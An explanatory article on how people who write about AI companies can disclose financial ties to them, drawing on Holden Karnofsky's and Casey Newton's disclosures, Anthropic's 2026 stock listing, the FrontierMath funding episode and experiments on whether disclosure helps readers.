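# Disclosing financial ties to AI labs when writing about AI companies

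## Why people who write about AI companies often have a stake in them

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could bias, or appear to bias, a judgement that others rely on. People who write about artificial intelligence often have a financial stake in the companies that build the leading AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A blogger who argues about how strictly governments should regulate these companies may own part of one, or the blogger's wife or the foundation that pays the blogger's salary may. Grantmakers, who decide which projects receive charitable money, and third-party evaluators, who test AI models or review companies' safety claims, can have the same ties.

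Having a conflict is different from acting on it. A writer with shares in a company can still be right about the company, and readers usually have no way to tell from the text whether the shares swayed the argument. The standard remedies therefore deal with the tie, or with what readers know about it, and don't wait for evidence of bias:

- Disclosure means telling the reader or decision-maker about the tie. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk and former grantmaker, told his readers that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.
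- Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of the conflict. A grantmaker whose husband works at an AI company might leave the room while colleagues vote on a grant that affects it.
- Divestment means selling or giving away the stake so that the interest ends. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

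Anthropic asks for more than disclosure from the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", a requirement that doesn't apply to people who write about Anthropic.

### The kinds of tie

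Equity is ownership of part of a company, either as shares or as options to buy shares. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, whatever its market price. Suppose an employee has options to buy at $50 and the share trades at $83. Each option would gain them $33. If the share falls to $60, it loses 28% of its value, but the gain on the option falls by 70%, to $10. Someone paid in options can therefore care much more about the share price than an ordinary shareholder does. AI companies also pay staff in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later.

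Employees earn options and stock units gradually, commonly over about four years, in a process called vesting. Those who leave early normally lose whatever has not vested. An employee who writes about the company therefore has a reason to want its value to rise and a reason beyond salary to keep the job. Former staff often keep their vested shares, so this tie can last for years after they leave. Even a researcher who resigns in protest and then campaigns against the company may still own part of it.

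A spouse's shares can matter as much as a writer's own. Karnofsky's wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) used the company's filing to put her holding at about 241.4 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. That count includes about 264,500 options and stock units in Karnofsky's name. At Anthropic's November 2026 public offering price of $83 a share, the holding is worth about $20 billion. A writer in this position can't simply divest, because the shares belong to someone else. When a reader asked Karnofsky in 2024 about reducing his exposure, he answered that selling was his wife's decision.

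Writers can also have ties to AI companies through an employer or a funder. A researcher at a nonprofit may own no shares and still depend on a donor whose wealth is in AI companies, and who can give more when those companies do well. The prospect of future donations can have a similar effect. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Charities in several fields are already preparing for it. An organisation that expects to ask Anthropic's employees for donations next year has some reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic now, though its accounts would not yet show the connection.

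Pledged shares are harder to classify. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating equity, and the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Someone who gives away shares worth $1 million with a three-to-one match sends $4 million to charity. If the price halves first, the charity gets $2 million. The donor no longer stands to gain personally from those shares but still has a reason to want the price to rise, and that reason may feel strong if the charity does important work.

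It also matters whether the donor has already handed over the shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but the company called these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Lichtenberg notes that Amodei still votes those shares but no longer owns them.

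The weakest tie is a broad index fund, which buys shares in every company on a standard list. Millions of people hold such funds in their pensions without choosing any of the companies. Anthropic's listing could reshape the main indexes, according to a June 2026 report carried by Euronext, the European stock exchange operator. Many writers may therefore come to own a little of Anthropic by default. If 2% of a $100,000 fund were in Anthropic, a 10% rise in the share price would add $200. The same rise would add about $2 billion to Daniela Amodei's holding at the $83 price. Readers have very little reason to care about the index fund, but good reason to want to know about a stake like hers.

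### A small circle of founders, funders and commentators

These ties are common in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, because its researchers, its donors and one of its largest companies came from a fairly small group of people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, according to the former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

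Several of Anthropic's early investors came from effective altruist and AI safety circles. They included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruist causes, invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*).

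Moskovitz and Tuna were also the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has long been one of the largest sources of money for work on AI risk. Karnofsky, who co-founded it, had once shared a home with Dario Amodei. Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, helped bring Moskovitz and Karnofsky together about a decade before the company existed. When Karnofsky announced his departure in 2024, Moskovitz wrote a comment thanking her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for the two men's first meeting, some fourteen years earlier.

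People still move between these organisations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He had spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team studying the stakes of advanced AI.

Someone who concluded in 2015 or 2020 that AI would soon transform the world had reason to study it and warn people about it, and also to work at an AI company or invest in one. This explains much of the overlap between people who write about AI companies and people who have a stake in them. Many of the best-informed commentators therefore have ties, and a reader who ignored all of them would lose much of the available expertise. This account draws on known careers and friendships rather than a survey, so it doesn't show what share of the field's writers have ties.

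Karnofsky's own career passes through most of the positions from which a conflict can arise:

- From 2014 he helped to build and run Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a project at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded earlier. He helped to run it until July 2023, according to Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*.
- From 2017 to 2021 he sat on the board of OpenAI.
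- In 2017 he married Daniela Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.
- On 29 April 2024 he left Open Philanthropy's staff and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute.
- In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models.

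Two of these moves changed Karnofsky's conflict of interest. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his part in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. That is close to recusal, although he kept his seat on the organisation's board at the time. When he moved to Anthropic in January 2025, he gained a salary and equity of his own in the company, where his interest had previously been through his wife.

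### Anthropic's listing on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) in history. The company and some existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The price reached $114.99 on the first day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) but closed at $97.17. By 23 November it had fallen to $87.64.

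Canelakes valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. This "fully diluted" figure includes the shares people would receive if they used all their options and other rights. Counting only the 13.4 billion shares that existed after the offering gives about $1.1 trillion. Press reports use both methods, so the fall Nolan describes, from $1.76 trillion on the first day to "closer to $1 trillion" a week later, probably reflects mostly a change in which shares are counted. The share price itself fell by about a tenth between the first day's close and 23 November.

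The listing affects disclosure first because anyone can now buy Anthropic shares. Previously the shares had no public market, and a journalist with no connection to the company would have struggled to buy any. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Readers could once guess who might hold Anthropic equity from where people had worked and whom they knew, but that guess is now much less reliable because any columnist with a brokerage account may own some.

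The listing also makes the shares easier to sell, though not for everyone at once. Existing holders usually sign lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling for a set period after an offering. Staff, former staff and insiders other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and further batches can be sold from 15 December. Even so, many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders must wait longest, up to 365 days, although they may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180.

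Holders of private shares often had no practical way to get rid of them, but that will no longer be true of Anthropic stock once the lock-ups end. A writer who still holds it after that has chosen to keep it, and readers can fairly ask why. The stock also has a public price that changes daily, sometimes in response to the news the writer is discussing. The holding listed for Daniela Amodei in October would have lost about $2.3 billion in value between the close of the first day of trading and 23 November.

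### Formal rules in other fields

Advertising, journalism and medicine all have written rules for such ties, some stricter than others. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, people who promote a product must clearly disclose any "material connection" to the seller, such as a payment or a family relationship, that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much it trusts them. The *New York Times* goes further in its ethics handbook and forbids journalists to own stock in companies they regularly cover, although they may hold diversified funds. A *Times* reporter with Anthropic shares would have to sell them or stop covering the company. Medical journals rely on disclosure instead, so a researcher with shares in a drug company can publish a study of its drug as long as readers learn of the holding. Many journals use a standard form from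 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list grants, fees, shares and stock options, mostly from the previous 36 months, and the journal publishes the answers or a summary of them.

None of these rules covers an independent blogger or forum writer who argues about AI policy. The newspaper's code applies to its staff, and the medical form applies to people who submit work to a journal. The endorsement guides come closest, since they apply to individuals and to social media. An Anthropic engineer who recommends Claude to followers on a personal account should disclose the job. But the guides concern marketing, and an essay on whether governments should slow AI development is not normally marketing, even if its author's family has billions of dollars at stake in the answer. An employer or a forum's moderators could impose their own rules.

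Outside those cases, disclosure is a matter of custom, and some writers disclose more than anyone could require. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he told readers that he had shown the post to communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it. Another writer could leave out such a note, or not mention owning shares, without breaking any of the rules described here.

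## Writing a disclosure: what to state, where to put it and when to update it

With no rule to follow, a writer who has a tie to an AI company must decide alone what to tell readers. This takes five steps: listing the ties, deciding which are material to the piece, wording the disclosure, placing it, and keeping it current. Karnofsky's posts are a good guide because he disclosed the same marriage and shares in at least five of them between February 2023 and early 2024. His wording and placement varied, and readers told him what they thought was missing.

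### Listing the ties

The writer first makes a private list of ties to AI labs, which should be longer than the published disclosure. It includes shares, options, stock units, past and present jobs, board seats, funders and charitable pledges, as well as the same ties for a spouse or close relative.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post of 10 February 2023, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, shows how many ties one article can involve. He recommended careers in AI safety and named organisations that readers might join or follow. In the footnotes he disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's co-founder and president, that she had worked at OpenAI, and that she had shares in both. He also noted that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, had formerly funded OpenAI and had given money to a Berkeley laboratory, several training programmes and three forecasting organisations. He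 sat on the boards of two of the nonprofits he recommended. A disclosure limited to investments would have left out most of these ties.

He doesn't mention in any of his five disclosures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is his brother-in-law. Many readers in AI safety circles already knew that, but a newcomer wouldn't.

### Deciding which ties are material

A tie is material to a piece if a reasonable reader might weigh the piece differently after learning of the tie. Writers can check this by asking what would happen to their stake if everyone accepted their argument. For example, an essay urging governments to delay new AI models could lower Anthropic's share price without mentioning Anthropic.

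Karnofsky applied this kind of test in the Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*, dated 20 February 2023. He declined to name companies already following his advice because he didn't want "a thing about whom I did and didn't link to". He still disclosed his wife's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, since he was advising companies like them.

The next post in the series, Cold Takes' *How major governments can help with the most important century*, carried no disclosure in its text or footnotes, though in it he advised governments to keep their options open and not to commit to specific regulations yet. He should have disclosed the tie there too, because regulation affects the value of every AI company, and someone who arrived from a search engine had no way of knowing that the author's wife was president of one. In his defence, he named no AI company and linked to the earlier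 post, and some of his advice, such as not ramping up research on more capable AI, did not obviously benefit Anthropic.

Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, is engaged to a software engineer at Anthropic. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, he promises to link to his disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry at large, even if the column never mentions Anthropic. A rule based on a column's subject is safer than one based on the companies it names, because writers can discuss a company's interests at length without naming it.

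Newton owns stock options in Vox Media, his former employer, but mentions them only when he writes about Vox or its site The Verge as institutions, not when he links to their stories. That seems sensible, because readers who see the same notice on every page soon stop reading it.

### Wording the disclosure

The basic facts to disclose are who has the tie, what it is and which company it concerns. Small differences in wording can make a tie seem much larger or smaller. On 10 February 2023 Karnofsky called his wife Anthropic's "co-founder and President"; ten days later he wrote only that she "works at" the company. Both statements were true, but the second would also describe a junior employee with a few stock options.

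By October his wording had improved. In *We're Not Ready*, which discussed whether the world should pause AI development, Karnofsky (2023) told readers that he was married to Anthropic's president and had "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". This makes it clear that he stands to gain too. He used the same sentence in 2024 in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, which listed openings at three AI companies. He added that he had ordered the companies by number of employees and had no part in hiring at any of them, which addresses the suspicions a reader of that post might have.

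On 6 June 2023 Karnofsky posted *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* on the Effective Altruism Forum. At first he disclosed his wife's position at Anthropic but not her shares, and asked readers not to "assume things about my takes on specific AI labs". One commenter objected that the job title meant little without some idea of her stake. Karnofsky replied that he had expected readers to assume she owned significant equity. He then edited the post to state that she had "significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI", and acknowledged that he should have included the OpenAI shares from the start, as he had in earlier posts.

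One reader took his request not to assume things as a claim that he could judge AI companies neutrally. Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant to dismiss the conflict. He said people had inferred from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on particular issues, and in more than one case they had been wrong. In the corrected version, he acknowledges that the tie "may affect my views", then adds a milder caution against guessing what those views are. The acknowledgment is an improvement, but he could have dropped the caution too, because a writer who tells readers how to weigh a conflict sounds as if he is arguing in his own favor.

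After the February 2023 posts, a reader asked Karnofsky what proportion of the shares his wife had legally pledged to charity. He answered that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI equity. These figures appeared only in the comments, not in any of the five disclosures. A writer who mentions a pledge should say whether it is binding. The size of what remains also matters. Daniela Amodei's holding is worth roughly $20 billion at the 2026 offering price, and an 80% pledge of a holding that size would leave $4 billion.

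### Whether to state the amount

Karnofsky described the holding only as "significant". He wrote that he didn't plan to disclose the exact amount and that readers didn't need it to put his statements in context. The commenter strongly disagreed. He argued that a billion dollars or two would hardly sway someone who already had substantial control over much larger sums as a grantmaker, but that tens of billions could, because money on that scale brings power even to people who mean to give it away. Anthropic's filing disclosed the amount more than three years later, and it was nearer the top of the commenter's range than the bottom.

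The words "has equity" give a reader little information because they stay accurate however much the stake's value changes. A writer who owned 0.01% of Anthropic in February 2025, when the company's valuation was $60 billion, according to Mathews and Goldman in *Fortune*, had a stake worth $6 million. At $1 trillion, a round figure slightly below the company's value at its November 2026 offering price, 0.01% is worth $100 million.

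The calculation leaves out dilution, which is the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. If Anthropic had increased its share count by a quarter in the meantime, the stake would have shrunk to 0.008% and be worth $80 million, still more than thirteen times the earlier figure.

A writer can reasonably object to stating what the shares are worth. The shares may belong to a spouse who values her privacy, and publishing a fortune can attract thieves and requests for money. An exact figure also goes out of date within days, now that the shares have a market price.

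Giving the value as a range meets most of these objections. Senior US officials report their investments in bands, such as $1,001 to $15,000, and a writer could do the same. A writer could instead state the number of shares, which lets readers work out the value on any day. Saying how much of the household's wealth is at stake also helps, since $50,000 in shares may matter more to someone with few other savings than $500,000 does to a billionaire. These details help writers with small holdings most, because readers told only that a writer "has equity" may imagine a much larger amount.

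### Placing it

Karnofsky tried most of the available places within about a year.

| Post | Date | Tie to AI companies, as he stated it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jobs that can help* | 10 February 2023 | Wife is Anthropic's co-founder and president and used to work at OpenAI; she has shares in both | Footnote to a list of labs with safety research teams |
| *What AI companies can do* | 20 February 2023 | Wife works at Anthropic and used to work at OpenAI; she has equity in both | Footnote 1, near the start; OpenAI tie again in footnote 5 |
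| *How major governments can help* | Early 2023 | None | None |
| *Playbook*, as corrected | 6 June 2023 | Wife is Anthropic's co-founder and president; she has significant equity in both companies | Main text, at the start of the part on AI labs |
| *We're Not Ready* | 27 October 2023 | Married to Anthropic's president; financial interest in both companies through her | Opening lines |
| *Good job opportunities* | Early 2024 | Married to Anthropic's president; financial interest in both companies through her | Footnote to Anthropic's name |

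A footnote keeps the text uncluttered, but many readers never open it, and it tends to get lost when someone quotes the post. Karnofsky partly made up for this in the post on AI companies. When he suggested that a nonprofit could control a for-profit company, he linked to OpenAI as the example and repeated in footnote 5, placed at that link, that his wife used to work there and owned equity in it. This gave readers who had skipped footnote 1 another chance to see the disclosure where the tie mattered most.

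He was less careful in the jobs post, where the disclosure is in a footnote about research careers. His case for taking other jobs at a "careful" AI company comes much later, with no disclosure beside it. The *Playbook* also presents his proposals for safety standards, which would constrain Anthropic and OpenAI, before it discloses his wife's shares in both companies. The opening lines are the best place for a disclosure when the tie bears on the whole argument, as it did in *We're Not Ready*. A long piece may also need a reminder further down.

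Newton repeats a standing disclosure in every piece to which the tie is relevant. He keeps the full text on a public page, emails new subscribers a link to it, and links to it from the home page and every edition of the newsletter. The page has room for details that would take up too much of a column. Newton explains there that he and his fiancé live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate, that his fiancé won't act as a source, and that he owns no individual stocks. The disclosure is unusually thorough, but its main gap for readers trying to judge the tie is that Newton doesn't mention whether his fiancé has Anthropic equity, though technology companies commonly pay engineers partly in shares.

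In 2024, the news site Vox told readers in a general notice that "grants from foundations and individual donors" partly supported its Future Perfect section, and that it made editorial decisions separately from fundraising. It also promised to disclose any donation a writer had made to an organisation that appeared in a story. Someone reading an article about Anthropic could not tell from this notice whether any of the section's donors owned part of the company. One sentence in the article naming the relevant funder and its stake in the company would fix that.

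Sometimes the host has to disclose a guest's financial ties. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed Karnofsky in July 2025, six months after he had joined Anthropic. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* says that his marriage gives him "a big financial stake" in Anthropic's success and makes it impossible for people to see him as independent, wherever he works. This is blunter than any of his own five disclosures. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked him directly whether the stake biased him, but only about three hours and forty minutes into the recording, so the disclosure relied mostly on the written introduction.

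### Keeping it current

Writers should review their disclosures after a new job, a marriage, a large sale of shares or a change of funder. Karnofsky's 2023 wording, "via my spouse", became incomplete in January 2025, when he took a job at Anthropic with equity of his own. Old posts stay online, so a date beside the disclosure shows which period it describes. A writer who corrects a disclosure should note the change in the post itself, not only in the comments.

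Newton dates his policy and added his engagement in the month it happened. That version, dated 21 February 2026, still became outdated within the year because his job changed. It describes him as a co-host of *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, but his personal site, *Casey Newton*, now lists *Hard Fork* as a past project and *Machine Gods* as the current one.

The most damaging delay comes when people need the information to make a decision and get it afterwards. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at its core. People found out in stages:

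- While the mathematicians were writing problems, Epoch told some of them that an AI company was paying but didn't say which. Many didn't know even that.
- In November 2024 Epoch published its paper on the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so, which it had requested but not yet received.
- On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record FrontierMath score. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a new version of the paper for "support in creating the benchmark".
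- In January 2025, after critics publicised the matter in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the critics that "we made a mistake in not being more transparent". He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI, but that Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to tell its contributors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* goes further and acknowledges that Epoch had always been free to tell them an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

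By then the mathematicians could no longer decide whether to contribute. Some critics thought contributors would have refused if they had known OpenAI could test its models on the problems as often as it liked. Besiroglu reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but frequent testing can help a company improve its models even if it doesn't train on the answers. The December acknowledgement was also too vague, because "support" could mean many things. Readers judging o3's score needed to know that OpenAI had seen most of the solutions.

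Epoch AI now lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its month and amount. The entries run to October 2026, when Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million. Readers can see how much Epoch depends on a donor and how recent the information is.

### A model disclosure

Suppose Priya Raman, an invented policy writer, publishes an essay arguing that governments should not require licences for new AI models. She could put this above the first paragraph:

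> Disclosure, updated 1 December 2026: I worked at Anthropic until March 2025 and still own shares in it worth between $1 million and $5 million, more than half of my household's wealth. I have promised half of them to charity, but the promise isn't legally binding. My husband works at OpenAI, and his pay includes stock. About a third of my employer's budget comes from Coefficient Giving. I argue here against licensing, which could lower the value of our shares. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI read this essay before publication.

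Each part gives the reader something to use:

- The date shows how old the facts are.
- Her former job suggests that she may have friends and inside knowledge at Anthropic as well as money in it.
- The range and the share of household wealth show that a fall in the price would hurt. A reader could not learn that from "I own shares".
- The sentence on the pledge tells readers that she could still keep all the shares.
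- Her husband's job shows that the family has a stake in two rival companies. The couple would gain from rules that favour the whole industry, whichever company does better.
- The funder's name lets readers look up that organisation's own ties to AI companies.
- The sentence on licensing shows which way any bias would run. If she had argued for licensing, the same shares would give readers less reason for suspicion.
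- The last sentence rules out one form of company influence on the text, though not the influence of friends or of her own hopes for the shares.

On social media, where a full disclosure won't fit, a writer could say "I own Anthropic shares and my husband works at OpenAI" and link to the full version.

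## Whether disclosure is enough for commentators

A disclosure helps readers only if they discount the writer's claims by about the right amount. It could harm them if writers who have disclosed a tie feel freer to exaggerate. Psychologists and economists have tested both possibilities, mostly with paid advisers in experiments and with doctors reading medical papers.

### Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing

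In the best-known experiment, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to advise other students on how much money was in jars of coins. Advisers could examine a jar closely, while the estimators who received their advice saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note in bold type under the advice disclosed the incentive to the estimator.

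Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full results for the 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between the advice and the estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

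Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, and their errors grew by 30%. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, suggest two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more. They may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. They may also feel that exaggerating is more acceptable once listeners have been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

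The coin-jar experiment was flawed because students tended to underestimate the jars. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than an honest guess, and distrusting it could make an estimator less accurate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment that the same researchers ran to address this problem. In it, 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to write out their conflict by hand. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but they still earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

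Other experiments have produced similar results. In a later coin-jar study, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers reputations to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. They added that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. However, some researchers have found that feedback or penalties for bad advice reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

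An essayist is in a different position from an anonymous student with a jar. Readers can check an essay's arguments and complain in public, as they did when Karnofsky left his wife's shares out of a post. That should discourage crude exaggeration. It does less about selective emphasis, such as spending ten paragraphs on a rival's failures and one on Anthropic's, because readers can't easily see what a fair balance would have been. Cain and colleagues were cautious about their original result too. "We do not believe that this is a general result," they wrote, in a passage reproduced in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*

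### Readers may ignore the disclosure or feel pressed by it

People who hear a disclosure can also find the advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). In the first of six experiments, they recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a chooser, who picked one of two dice to roll for small prizes. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it, but conflicted advisers won something only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers recommended B, 53% of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, compared with 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but refusing it now meant openly denying the adviser a prize.

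Much of this pressure came from the adviser's presence. In another of the experiments, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 52% when they learned of it from a private note in their instructions. In a further experiment, 88% followed the advice in front of the adviser, but 50% did once the adviser had left and they could change their minds.

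*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of bias. This result probably doesn't apply well to essays, because someone reading a blog post alone doesn't have to turn the author down face to face. It may apply better inside AI safety, where readers often know the author. A researcher who disagrees publicly with a friend at Anthropic could have the same worry.

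When readers don't know the author, the more likely problem is that disclosure makes no difference. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which of 838 peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* would see authors' conflict forms, in a trial covering 1,480 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the forms gave an average rating of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. When authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it gave an average of 2.96 and those who didn't gave 2.85, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers nevertheless said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them.

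UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers lacked clear guidance on how to adjust their ratings. They may also have had little need to adjust them, because a reviewer can examine a paper's methods directly, and a sound trial is still sound if a drug company paid for it. Readers of an essay about Anthropic's safety culture usually have much less to examine.

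*Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions* (Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues) describes the trial most like reading an essay. In 2016, 749 British doctors read a review article on gout or indigestion with one of four conflict statements attached. The statements made no significant difference to their confidence in the article's conclusions. Only about a tenth of the invited doctors volunteered, so the sample may not be typical. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, also found no significant effect, but its results were too imprecise to rule one out. However, *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an earlier trial in which *BMJ* readers found an article on shingles less believable when its authors declared that they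 worked for a drug company.

Disclosure may even make a writer more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. Karnofsky's disclosure, "I am married to Anthropic's president", could easily work this way, since readers learn from it that he has a stake in the company and probably knows a lot about it.

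### Disclosure can deter people from taking on a conflict

The most encouraging results concern conflicts that people can still avoid. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help other people estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. Disclosure backfired again among 97 advisers who had no choice about their conflict. They overstated the number by about 92 dots on average if they had to disclose and by 29 if they didn't.

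The researchers then let another 101 advisers choose between a payment for accuracy and a larger one for getting the other person to guess too high. Of the advisers who would not have to disclose, 63% took the larger payment, compared with 33% of those who would. As a result, people guessed better when disclosure was required, with 35% coming within ten dots of the right answer, compared with 14% without disclosure. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when nobody would learn of it, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. In the voluntary case, the researchers told the other person whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. The result may depend on that notice, which readers of a blog don't get.

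A columnist thinking of buying Anthropic shares now that they trade publicly is in much the same position as these advisers. If an editor required a disclosure above every article on AI, the columnist might decide not to buy them. Karnofsky could not avoid his conflict so easily, because he married Daniela Amodei years before Anthropic existed.

### Working out how much to discount

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of all AI companies are good and half are bad, and that an author either praises or criticises each one. An author with no stake praises 80% of the good companies and 20% of the bad ones. An author with a stake in the industry praises 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. If each of them writes about 100 good and 100 bad companies, the results are:

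| | Good companies | Bad companies | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, no stake | 80 | 20 | 80% chance the company is good |
| Praise, stake | 90 | 60 | 60% chance the company is good |
| Criticism, no stake | 20 | 80 | 80% chance the company is bad |
| Criticism, stake | 10 | 40 | 80% chance the company is bad |

Praise from the author with a stake is weak evidence, because that author also praises most bad companies. The same author's criticism is as informative as anyone else's but half as common, so a reader who follows only this author will miss many of the problems. Real authors can also stay silent, which readers can't correct for because there is no article to discount.

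A second author with no stake can help. If both authors praise a company, and they reached their views independently, the chance that it is good rises to about 86%. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice, but only under near-perfect conditions. People had to see both opinions at once and know which adviser had the conflict, and the bias had to be obvious. Independent second opinions are also hard to find in a field where many writers share friends and funders.

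### Arguments against the author's own interest

In 2024 Karnofsky made a similar defense. He wrote that what he advocated would almost always lower the value of his family's equity, if it had any effect, and that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development. If so, his case for a pause deserves about as much weight as the same case made by someone with no shares. He added that he didn't expect everyone to agree or to find this reassuring.

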